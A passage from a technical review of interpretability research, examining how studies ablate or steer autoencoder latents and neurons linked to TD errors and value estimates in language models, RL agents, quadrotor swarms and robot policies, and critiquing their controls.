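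Llama 3 70B earned significantly more points than chance and often found the best path, while the 8B version performed roughly at chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted three simple models to the larger Llama's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower if the fitted model gave those choices higher probabilities. The Q-learner scored 2729, the myopic learner 2864, and a model that repeats frequent past actions 5745, which is worse than guessing.

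A paired test across the 100 runs favors the Q-learner over the myopic learner (p = 0.001), but the difference is small. A myopic learner that starts with equal values has no preference at the first step, because neither choice is ever rewarded there. If the two models predict the second choice equally well, the whole gap of 135 comes from the opening moves. Llama chose 2,300 of these itself, so the Q-learner would then have given Llama's actual opening move a typical probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for the myopic learner. Llama's behavior therefore shows some sign of looking ahead, but a Q-learner explains only a little of how Llama opens an episode.

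### Ablating the TD latent in block 34

The autoencoders for this task were trained on 18,000 activation vectors per block, from 60 choices per run and 100 runs of each of three versions of the game. In the two extra versions, either the points or the destinations change partway through a run. Demircan and colleagues added them because a change of rules produces large TD errors, and a latent that carries the error should react.

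The best-matching latent was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. In the plotted runs, it jumped at unexpected rewards and unexpected arrivals, much as the reference learner's TD error did. Its reaction to arrivals is useful evidence that it does more than copy the latest reward, because an arrival brings no points.

To test whether Llama uses the TD latent, they set it to zero and replaced the output of block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction before each choice. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and the Q-learner predicted its choices less well. As a control, they repeated the edit with the block-34 latent that had the lowest correlation with the TD error, and this did not make the Q-learner's predictions worse.

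The control run also used a reconstruction, so losing the reconstruction error probably did little harm to the fit by itself. But the paper compares the points earned by the ablated Llama only with those earned by the unedited one, so the reconstruction may account for part of the drop in points.

It is less clear whether the TD latent matters more than other active latents, because Demircan and colleagues do not report how active the control latent was. If the control was rarely active, the experiment shows only that removing an active latent hurts, and removing a latent for "there is an apple here" might have hurt just as much. Only a few dozen latents per block varied during this game, so a researcher could ablate each one and see where the TD latent ranks.

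An edit that simply made Llama's choices more random should also lower both points and fit. The timing of the damage would help distinguish such an edit from one that removes only the error signal. Once a learner predicts every outcome correctly, its TD errors are close to zero, so ablating them should have little effect. Removing only the error signal should therefore do most of its damage early in a run and again after the rules change, while general damage should appear throughout. The two versions of the game that change partway through would suit this test well.

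Demircan and colleagues average the reference learner's TD error over four transitions, or two full episodes, which adds another uncertainty. They justify this by noting that a transformer can draw on several past episodes at once, which makes it more like a learner that replays stored experience than one that updates only on the latest step. This is reasonable, but a latent with a correlation of 0.58 may reflect whether recent outcomes were better than expected overall rather than the error of the step just taken, and the ablation doesn't distinguish the two.

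### Scaled or clamped

A second edit in the same game used the value −10. In the conference version, Demircan and colleagues write that they scaled the TD latent by −10. In the first version, from October 2024, Demircan and colleagues wrote that they clamped it by −10. Everything else in the two descriptions agrees, but the words describe different experiments:

| Activation before the edit | After scaling by −10 | After clamping at −10 |
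|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −10 |
| 2 | −20 | −10 |

Clamping gives the latent the same value at every step, so it erases all information about when the latent was active. Scaling multiplies the latent's activation by −10, which keeps that information. If the latent correlated with the TD error at 0.58 before the edit, the scaled latent correlates at −0.58.

After the edit, the highest correlations in later blocks fell substantially for both Q-values and TD errors. With clamping, this would suggest that later blocks depend on the information in the latent, but with scaling it could mean that the signal reached them with its sign reversed. The autoencoders for later blocks were trained on unedited activations, and their latents can't be negative. A latent that normally rises with the TD error would therefore stay at zero when it received the reversed signal, and the search for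 the highest correlation would miss a signal that was still there. Reporting the strongest negative correlations as well, or training new autoencoders on the edited activations, would show whether this happened.

An edit this large may also push later activations outside the range the autoencoders were trained on, in which case the autoencoders would describe those activations poorly regardless of what Llama is computing. Scaling a control latent in the same way would reveal such an effect, but the paper compares these correlations only with those of the unedited Llama. The scaling result therefore shows that the TD latent's direction strongly affects later blocks, but it is much weaker evidence that those blocks compute Q-values from it.

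### Predicting a Q-learner's moves

In the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 separate Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 × 5 grid. Reaching the goal earned +1 and every other step earned −1. Llama read the record of an agent's positions, moves and rewards and predicted the agent's next move, rather than acting itself. This problem is more complicated but has a known answer, because the Q-values and TD errors now belong to the agent that produced the moves.

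Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but this could have come from learning patterns in the agents' moves without using the rewards. When the researchers kept the moves the same but replaced the rewards with random values of +1 or −1, Llama predicted the moves less well. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but it made Llama's predictions worse later in the record.

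Another control gave a result less consistent with TD learning. When the researchers reversed the sign of every reward, Llama's predictions got worse, but by less than when they removed the rewards altogether. With the signs reversed, every ordinary step earns a point and reaching the goal loses one, so a learner trying to maximize these rewards would learn to avoid the goal, and its predictions should be worse than if it had seen no rewards. One explanation is that Llama used the unusual reward partly to locate the goal, whatever the reward's sign. The prompt also told Llama that the aim was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

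Demircan and colleagues ablated four latents by setting them to zero, one in each of four blocks from block 40 onwards. Each latent had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. They used four instead of one to get a stronger effect on behavior. Ablating these latents made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while ablating the least correlated latents in the same blocks changed them very little. Ablating the TD latents also lowered correlations with the agents' Q-values and TD errors in later blocks.

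This is in some ways a cleaner test than the two-step game, where an edit that changes how Llama plays also changes the reference learner's experience.

However, the higher correlations are less impressive than they look, because the TD error in this task was an average over the agent's entire history. After 300 steps, a new transition counts for only 1/300 of that average, so a single surprise hardly changes it. The average changes slowly and mostly reflects how much the agent still has to learn. Many latents could correlate with it, including one that represents the length of the history.

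A latent that fades over the record could also affect the predictions without carrying any TD error. The agents chose many of their early moves at random, and this share fell steadily over the first 15 episodes, so a good predictor should spread its probabilities early in the record and concentrate them later. If the four latents indicated that the agent was still exploring, ablating them would make Llama's predictions worse. Ablating control latents that fade in the same way but are otherwise unrelated to the TD error would test this explanation. The latents with the lowest correlation with the TD error probably don't fade in that way, since fading alone would give them a high correlation.

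### The look-up objection

A reviewer of the paper suggested that Llama might not estimate values at all. Demircan and colleagues tested this with the look-up model, which copies the actions from the best episode so far. In each state, the model gives the copied action a score of 1 and the others a score of 0, then converts the scores into probabilities. One fitted parameter controls how strongly it prefers the copied action.

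In the two-step game, the Q-learner predicted Llama's choices better than the look-up model did. On the 5 × 5 grid, the look-up model's predictions were very similar to Llama's. This is expected, because with a fixed start and goal a trained agent repeats the same path, and copying the best episode works well.

The researchers therefore built a harder version, with a 7 × 7 grid and a new random starting position in every episode, so the best episode gave no information about most of the grid. The look-up model stayed near chance, while Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves. The researchers also examined states that had appeared only in the middle of earlier paths. The look-up model guessed in these states, but Llama's probabilities for the agent's actions were considerably higher and close to those of a Q-learning agent that sometimes explores. Latents correlated more strongly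 with Q-values than with look-up values on both grids, and the difference was larger on the 7 × 7 grid.

This is a good argument against the look-up model as a description of Llama's behavior. It does not extend to the interventions, because the grid ablations used the 5 × 5 version, where the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. If the four ablated latents helped Llama copy the best path, ablating them would have worsened Llama's predictions in much the same way. Repeating the ablation on the larger grid would distinguish between the two explanations.

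Ruling out look-up also leaves other explanations. The prompt gives Llama its coordinates at every step, so it could work out where the goal is and predict whichever move leads toward it. A model that planned this way would handle new starting positions as easily as Llama does, without learning any values from errors. Its latents would also correlate with Q-values. With these rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the best action *n* steps from the goal has a Q-value of about 2 − *n*, so a latent representing the distance to the goal would have an almost perfect negative correlation with the Q-value.

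The two-step game has the same problem. A player that remembers which fruit each move leads to and what reward each choice gives at that fruit can find the best path by planning. In the third task, Demircan and colleagues compared TD learning with a learner that builds a map of its surroundings, but they did not fit a planner to Llama's choices in the other two.

### Learning a graph without rewards

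The third task has no actions or rewards. Llama predicted the next word in a sequence such as "cake, horse, gift". Each word stood for a node in a hidden graph, and the sequence came from a random walk, which moves at each step to one of the current node's neighbors. The graph has 15 nodes in three communities of five, and each community has two bottleneck nodes that connect it to the others.

TD learning can still play a part here because its errors do not have to concern rewards. The successor representation records, for each state, how often the learner expects to visit every other state in the future, with later visits counting for less:

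$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the walk is at *s′* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a walk always goes from A to B to C and then stops. With γ = 0.9, the row for A is (1, 0.9, 0.81), because the walk is at A now, will be at B in one step and at C in two. If only C has a reward, and that reward is 1, multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and adding the results gives A a value of 0.81. A learner that knows the successor representation can therefore recalculate values quickly when the rewards change.

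The TD error for learning it has one entry per state:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{1}_{s} + \gamma\, M(s',:) - M(s,:)$$

Here **1**<sub>s</sub> is a vector with a 1 for the current state and zeros elsewhere, and M(s,:) is the row of *M* for state *s*. Suppose the learner has the correct row for B, (0, 1, 0.9), but its row for A is still (1, 0, 0). Moving from A to B gives the error (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0.9) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.9, 0.81). The error is zero for A and positive for the other two states, because the learner's row for A has zeros for them.

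In the community graph, nodes in the same community have similar successor representations, because a random walk tends to stay within a community for a while. Llama's activations developed the same structure over its blocks. From about block 20, a linear classifier could also identify bottleneck nodes from the activations, even though the node names changed from run to run.

The rival explanation is a learner that counts how often each node follows each other node, which gives the probability of every single step. Demircan and colleagues compared the best latents for both learners over 20 runs of 401 words:

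| Target | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.49 |
| TD error of the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise under the transition probabilities | 0.18 |

A method that compares whole sets of activations, without any autoencoder, gave the same ranking. However, part of the large gap between the two error signals may come from smoothing, because the TD error was again averaged over the entire history, while the formula for surprise uses only the latest transition.

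The researchers then ablated the best TD latent, which was in block 64, and Llama's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Even the best possible predictor would average only 25%, because each node has four neighbors and the walk chooses among them at random. Dividing each accuracy by 25% gives the share of predictions that named a real neighbor of the current node, which fell from about 97% to about 76%.

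The ablation also distorted the community structure in block 65 and reduced later latents' correlations with the successor representation. But correlations with the TD error soon recovered in later blocks. Llama may have recomputed the signal from the words in the prompt, which later blocks can still access, or other latents in block 64 may have carried a copy. If later blocks built the successor representation from TD errors, one might expect it to recover too, although few blocks remain after block 64 in which it could.

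The fall in accuracy also doesn't quite match the theory. Predicting the next word requires only a list of each node's neighbors, and Demircan and colleagues point out that it doesn't require knowledge of the bottlenecks. An edit that damaged only information about the graph's long-range structure could have left the accuracy at 24.3%. Llama may use the successor representation for its predictions anyway, since a node's neighbors have high entries in it. Alternatively, the ablated latent may have carried local information, or the reconstruction may have lost some. The paper reports no control ablation for this task, so all of these explanations remain possible.

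### Repeating the tests in Gemma and Qwen

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. On the grid and the graph, the results closely matched Llama's. In the two-step game, Gemma and Qwen played worse than Llama, and the reinforcement learning models predicted their choices less accurately. The correlations between Gemma's and Qwen's latents and the Q-learner's values and errors were still similar to Llama's.

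The two-step result suggests that a model can have latents resembling TD errors and still play poorly. Gemma and Qwen may have the signal but not use it, or the latents may represent something that any capable language model extracts from a list of choices and scores. Ablation could distinguish these cases. If ablating Gemma's best TD latent did not change its choices but ablating Llama's did, that would support the claim that Llama in particular uses the signal. The replications tested behavior, decoding and correlations but did not include ablations, so the causal evidence comes only from Llama.

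Each autoencoder was also trained on a single task, so it is unknown whether the latent in block 34 is related to TD errors in other games. Demircan and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that they did not trace how Llama computes the signal, and suggest attention heads that copy earlier patterns in the prompt as one place to look.

### Value neurons in reasoning models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals when the prompt contains a problem but no rewards. Most of their experiments use Qwen models whose weights had been updated by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The state is the text so far, each new word or word fragment is an action, and the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the answer is correct.

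The models have no value output, so Xu and colleagues trained a value probe to estimate the chance of success from the activations of one layer of the language model. The probe is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to reduce its own TD error.

They then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They measured its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen problem the model goes on to solve than to one it fails. Next, they removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The AUC stayed about the same even when fewer than 1% of the inputs were left. They call these remaining inputs value neurons, after brain cells that respond to how much a reward is worth.

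Predicting success from the question alone may not require much knowledge of value. In a later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues applied a probe trained on one set of math problems to another set, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe had an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.661 for the length of the question. At the end of a finished answer, where the model can use its own reasoning, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 in the four models they tested.

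A value neuron also differs from a TD latent because it is a single coordinate of the activation vector, and the researchers selected it using labels for which answers were right. A latent is a direction that usually involves many coordinates, and the autoencoder finds it without labels. A coordinate is rarely zero and usually holds part of many features. In the two-neuron example with concepts A, B and C, zeroing the first neuron changes (0.7, 0.7), which represents C, to (0, 0.7), which looks like a weaker B. Ablating the latent for C would remove C without creating a false sign of B.

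Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For comparison, they zeroed a random 1% of the coordinates in the same layer. The unedited model solved 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
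| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The drops are far too large to be chance, and they show that the model depends heavily on the coordinates the probe relies on most, but not that these coordinates matter because they carry value. A model may not need to estimate its chance of solving a problem in order to solve it, much as a trained actor-critic agent can play without its critic. The model might use such an estimate to decide when to check its work, for instance, but losing it would hardly explain a fall from 75.2% to 1.2%. More likely, these coordinates also carry much else that the model needs.

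Random coordinates are a weak control if the value neurons have unusually large activations, because zeroing them then makes a much larger change. In the later version, Xu and colleagues also compared the value neurons with four other features known for extreme activations or outsized influence. Zeroing coordinates with extremely large activations left accuracy on MATH500 almost unchanged, at 76.0%. Of the four, zeroing the "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between activation vectors, lowered accuracy the most, to 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0%.

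These controls make it less likely that size alone explains the damage, but all of them come from layer 2, where zeroing the value neurons did the least damage. It is unknown whether size explains the collapse in layer 5. The damage in layer 2 also varied by task. Zeroing the value neurons there lowered accuracy by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500 and 40.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but by only 16.0 on ARC's science questions.

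Many of the value neurons seem to be informative about success even before the model is trained on any reward for correct answers. The later version compares the original Qwen model with two models that other researchers trained from it by reinforcement learning. In the top 1% of coordinates, the original model shared roughly 44% of its value neurons with each of them (calculated from the reported overlap scores), compared with about 1% expected by chance.

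### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons become more active when a reward exceeds expectations and less active when it falls short, much like a TD error. Xu and colleagues searched for coordinates that behave the same way while a language model reasons. They chose problems on which the value probe was badly wrong. In each layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they then selected 50 coordinates that had a period of high activation when the model succeeded despite a low prediction from the probe, and a period of low activation when it failed despite a high one.

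The main example is neuron 1517 in layer 5. On one problem where the probe predicted failure, the neuron's activation rose sharply around the 300th token, when the model reached a key conclusion, and again near the final answer. On another problem, where the probe predicted success, the activation dropped between the 400th and 600th tokens, when the model made a mistake.

These examples come from a search over thousands of coordinates that selected for such peaks and dips, so it is unsurprising that they show them. The same neuron also qualified on a second set of math problems, which is better evidence. The later version adds a quantitative measure for the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a probe's predictions and the TD errors, which averaged 0.28 across layers. That figure includes only errors larger than 0.3, and the correlation was lower at the other three thresholds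 tested (0.15 at a threshold of 0.1).

To link the value neurons to the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers. This moved the peaks and dips of neuron 1517, whereas zeroing a random 20% of coordinates left them mostly in place. They conclude that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. But this edit removes twenty times as many coordinates per layer as the one that had already cut the smaller model's accuracy to between 1.2% and 37.0%. After that much damage, almost any later neuron that depends on the content of the reasoning would probably behave differently. Comparing neuron 1517 with other neurons in the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to prediction errors. The experiment also doesn't test what the dopamine neurons do for the model, because it edits only the value neurons.

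In the later version, Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as offering "preliminary insights" and name two unresolved problems. One is the large activations, and the other is the probe's stability, meaning whether a probe trained on a fresh set of the model's answers would pick the same coordinates. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that they say improved their understanding of the results, but they do not give its findings.

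## Interventions inside trained agents and robot policies

No published study appears to have edited a latent in a Q-network or critic and reported both the values and the TD errors before and after the edit. DuPlessie's ablations in a Ms. Pacman network come closest, but cover only Q-values on selected frames. Most other experiments on agents trained by reinforcement learning edit the network's own channels and measure how the agent plays. Robotics researchers edit latents, but report movements, collisions and completed tasks rather than values.

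### A maze agent trained to find cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that sees an image of a maze and can move in four directions or stand still. Other researchers had trained it with PPO, rewarding it for reaching cheese that was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

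A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and picked out 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by resampling, which means running the network on one maze while replacing the channels' activations with those recorded in a second maze. If the channels represent only the position of the cheese, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's output.

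They applied this test in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The results are less clear in a comparison with 11 randomly chosen channels. Here Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, which makes all the numbers small because most squares offer no real choice.

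| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved. But about 70% of their effect remained when it did not move, so these channels probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues also suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action in general.

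Their most striking edit changed one activation out of 32,768. They set a single position in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this without playing out each game, they took the direct path from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it:

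$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

With the cheese removed, *P* averaged 0.647 over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value in each, raised it to 0.695. The probabilities multiply along a path, so if every step had these values, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also receive information about the cheese by other routes.

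Mini and colleagues report action probabilities and paths but not value estimates. PPO also trains a critic, so the same edit could test whether the critic relies on these channels. If it does, moving the represented cheese closer to the agent should raise the value estimate, even though the real cheese has not moved.

### Several targets in Heist

In Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening locks on the way to a gem. Researchers later trained a smaller network on this game, also with PPO. In a test maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of runs.

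Surprisingly, such a crude edit changes the agent's target and still leaves the agent able to navigate. This is probably because the layer's activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and rise toward zero as it collects the objects. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game. Consistent with this explanation, the agent always went to the remaining arm when activations in the other three were set to zero.

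The layer's average activation would probably correlate with value, because an agent that has collected more keys is closer to its reward. Editing this average also changes what the agent does. A researcher looking for a value estimate could easily take this average for one, although it may represent only how much of the maze is left.

The Heist experiment also edited latents, which is rare in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained autoencoders with four latents per channel on two layers. When reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent's performance was 99.6% of the original for one layer and 102% for the other. They then clamped one latent at one position in the maze and recorded which object the agent went to. The same latent could attract the agent to different objects depending on the clamping value, and single channels behaved similarly.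 The researchers concluded that the network itself distinguishes the objects by the strength of shared features rather than by a separate feature for each one.

This conclusion seems plausible but not secure. Most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they are weak evidence of what the latents do in ordinary play. The autoencoders may also have copied the channels, in which case the latents would match the channels whatever the network represents. Knowing how many latents were active at once would help rule this out.

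### Plans and values in the Sokoban agent

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the Sokoban agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent is an actor-critic network with 96 channels in its three recurrent layers. The researchers edited channels rather than autoencoder latents, which probably makes little difference here because the earlier autoencoders matched the network's concepts no better than its channels did.

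Of the 96 channels, 59 were classified as path channels, which represent future moves. If the channel for "box moves right" is active on a square, the network plans to push a box to the right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

To test whether the agent depends on this information, they erased the channels' memory by setting their previous activations to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current image. This is gentler than an ordinary ablation because the channels can still respond to what is on the board, so their activations stay closer to their usual range. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels,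 which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

A second test edited the channels on each of 10,000 recorded transitions and measured how often this made the agent choose a different move, as intended. It compared the results with those from edits based on linear probes.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the move as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action over the whole board | 99.7% |
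| Channels for the movement of boxes | 86.3% |
| Linear probe for the movement of boxes | 82.5% |
| Channels for the movement of the agent | 53.2% |
| Linear probe for the movement of the agent | 20.7% |

The highest score is the least informative, since changing a channel that stores only the next action is almost the same as changing the action itself. The channels for the agent's own movement score low partly because the test included all moves, and these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

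Other edits changed the plan itself. When a planned path runs into a wall, the network produces a negative activation there, which spreads back along the path and erases it. On one large level, forcing the activations near the wall to be positive produced a plan that went through the wall. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit on transitions from 512 levels where part of a plan had just collapsed next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

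They also suggest that the path channels resemble a Q-function. Positive activations spread from the targets and negative ones from obstacles, much as reward information would. When two paths compete for the same box, the connections between the channels strengthen the more active path and suppress the other. In their 2024 study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no mechanism for choosing between plans, such as a comparison of values. The later paper identifies one, but the evidence that it compares values is weak.

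The best evidence against a literal Q-function comes from the researchers' own experiment. They built a level with two routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and set the network's memory so that both planned paths were two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter route. The network therefore seems to prefer whichever path connects first, and the stronger path if they tie. In ordinary play this usually favors short routes, because a plan grows only about one square with each convolution.

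The agent loses 0.1 points on every step, so six extra pushes should lower the Q-value by about 0.6 before discounting. The path channels' activations did not reflect that difference. The network would not normally start with two paths completed to exactly this point, but the experiment still shows that the strength of a path's activation is not an estimate of its return. The path channels are better described as representing preferences between moves.

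Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably computes its value estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would fit the earlier finding that probes need the whole grid to predict value well. They do not report the critic's output before and after an edit, though this would be easy to test. A researcher could add five squares to the agent's planned path in a recorded state and check whether the value estimate falls by roughly 0.5.

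### Quadrotors with editable latents

Das and colleagues, whose method for selecting latents was described earlier, also measured in detail how editing those latents changed the quadrotors' behavior. The policy flies eight simulated quadrotors around obstacles to their goals. The edited layer has only 30 activations and comes right after the network combines information about each quadrotor, its neighbors and the obstacles.

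A second policy chooses the edits in flight, separately for each robot. For each selected latent with activation *z*, it outputs a multiplier *m* and an offset *c*:

$$z' = m\,z + c$$

The multiplier can range from 0.5 to 10 and the offset from −0.1 to 0.1. The second policy's inputs are the selected latents, its own previous edit and information about the new task, such as a target velocity. It learns through PPO from a reward for that task.

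The table gives results for two tasks, following a set velocity and flying in square formations of four robots. The formation error is the average relative deviation of the distances between robots from those in a perfect square. For each task, all methods were tested in the same 1,000 environments.

| Intervention | Velocity error (m/s) | Flights without collisions | Formation error | Flights without collisions |
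|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Constant push along one decoder direction | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Learned multipliers only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Learned offsets only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned multipliers and offsets | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |
| Learned correction to the motor commands | 0.269 | 87.7% | 0.247 | 94.6% |

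Scaling latents alone had almost no effect on either task, possibly because scaling leaves an inactive latent at zero, while an offset can switch it on. Offsets alone steered the robots well but caused many more collisions, and adding scaling removed most of these. In a third task, the full method reduced surveillance camera detections of a robot from about 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, and 96.5% of flights were collision-free. Offsets alone reduced detections by nearly as much, but only 45.8% of those flights were collision-free.

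The constant push is closest to the usual way of steering a language model. It used the latent that best matched the target behavior, yet it barely improved velocity tracking and made the formations worse. None of the robots in the formation task reached their goals safely. Evidently, a latent can track formation quality well without being a reliable way to control it. The right change depends on where the other robots are, but a constant push is the same wherever they are.

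Das and colleagues ran the formation task with the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction in place of the original activations. The error was 0.284, compared with 0.280 for the original policy, so the gains do not come from inserting the autoencoder. Fine-tuning the original policy for formations reduced the error only to 0.199 and lowered the share of flights without collisions to 93.5%.

The experiment provides less clear evidence about the latents themselves. The original policy never receives information about cameras, so avoiding them depends on the second policy's information, and the latents are only the means by which it acts. The learned correction to the motor commands did worse with the same information, reward and amount of training, so the latents are a good place to intervene. When Das and colleagues let the second policy edit all 30 activations directly, the formation error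 rose to 0.797. This suggests that a small set of latents is easier to control, but they did not compare the selected latents with randomly chosen ones, which a policy trained to use them might exploit almost as well.

The experiment does not test value estimates either. The second policy, trained with PPO, has its own critic, but that critic estimates the return on the new task. The experiment does not use anything a critic learned about reaching goals during the original policy's training.

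### Robot policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and output movements, usually without a value estimate.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders on five such models, selected latents that were more active on tasks involving a given concept than on other tasks, and ablated these latents one at a time. In 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model, the ablation had no effect on success.

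However, at most layers of the movement-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, ablating a single latent lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more in at least 40% of latent-task pairs. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA, the share was below 10% at almost every layer. Model width did not explain the difference.

Grant and colleagues infer that some ablations had no effect because several latents carry each concept. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why other ablations did damage. If removing a latent for "basket" also breaks tasks that have no basket in them, the latent probably does something more general than its label suggests. Comparing the damage on tasks with and without the concept would help to distinguish such latents from those specific to the concept.

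The way the researchers insert the autoencoder also affects the success rate before any latent is edited. These models plan many movements at once, and an autoencoder can process each movement's activations separately or average them first. π0.5 succeeded on 81% of runs with separate processing but 3% with averaging, while X-VLA improved from 51% to 80% with averaging. For OpenVLA-OFT, averaging reduced success from 80% to 7%, but this drop disappeared when the researchers added the reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the original activations with it.

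The original OpenVLA is even more sensitive because it chooses each movement from a set of discrete steps, so a small reconstruction error can make it choose the wrong one. Inserting an autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced its success to zero. Jin and colleagues were still able to test latents in this model, probably because their edits keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. According to Grant and colleagues' summary of the results, suppressing latents that match events in the robot's behavior reduced the success of both OpenVLA and π0.5.

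Increasing a latent's activation can redirect a robot as well as disrupt it. Grant and colleagues describe work by Swann and colleagues in which latents in π0.5 influenced which object a real robot arm chose when the instruction was empty. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) treats this kind of edit, which fixes a latent at a large value, as the test of whether a model uses the latent. That test seems too lenient, because setting a latent far above its normal range reveals less about its ordinary role than ablating it does.

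Even a clean edit may not show what a latent represents. If the basket was always in the same place in the demonstrations, a latent for the basket and a latent for that place would be active in the same situations, and ablating either one would break the task. Grant and colleagues therefore tried to separate objects from locations by replacing whole activations rather than single latents. While π0.5 worked on one task, they overwrote the activations in two of its late layers with those recorded during another. In simulation, its movements followed the other task's path 99.6% of the time, and its success rate on the assigned task fell to 2.6%. A random change of the same size had no such effect.

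They repeated this with a real arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with the copied activations, and to the object without them. The copied activations evidently specified a target position, but a researcher who had only watched the arm complete its tasks could easily have thought they represented the object.

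### Testing on recorded states

Running an agent or robot with an edit in place shows how small effects accumulate. But once the edit changes an action, the edited and unedited agents start to receive different observations. If an edit changes the action on 2% of steps, only about 13% of games will be unaffected after 100 steps (0.98<sup>100</sup>). Das and colleagues started both agents in the same 1,000 environments, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't prevent them from diverging.

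A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows why the return says so little about value estimates. Let π be the original policy, π′ the edited one and *J* the expected discounted return. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\right]$$

The average is over games played by the edited agent. *Q*<sup>π</sup> and *V*<sup>π</sup> are the true values under the original policy, so each term is what the agent gains or loses by its choice at that step. The terms do not include the network's own value estimates, so an edit to the actor alone could halve the return without changing the critic's estimate for any state.

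Recording the critic's output during play doesn't solve the problem, because the output also falls if the agent has reached worse positions. The solution is to record games first, then run the edited and unedited networks on the same recorded states. The made-up numbers below show the average value estimate for two sets of recorded games.

| Source of the recorded states | Unedited critic | Edited critic |
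|---|---|---|
| Games played by the unedited agent | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Games played by the edited agent | 3.5 | 2.9 |

A researcher who only let the two agents play would see the average estimate fall by 2.1, from 5.0 to 2.9. The edit directly accounts for 0.8 of this drop, measured on the unedited agent's states. The other 1.3 comes from the edited agent reaching worse states. On those states, the edit's direct effect is slightly smaller, at 0.6, so both rows are worth reporting.

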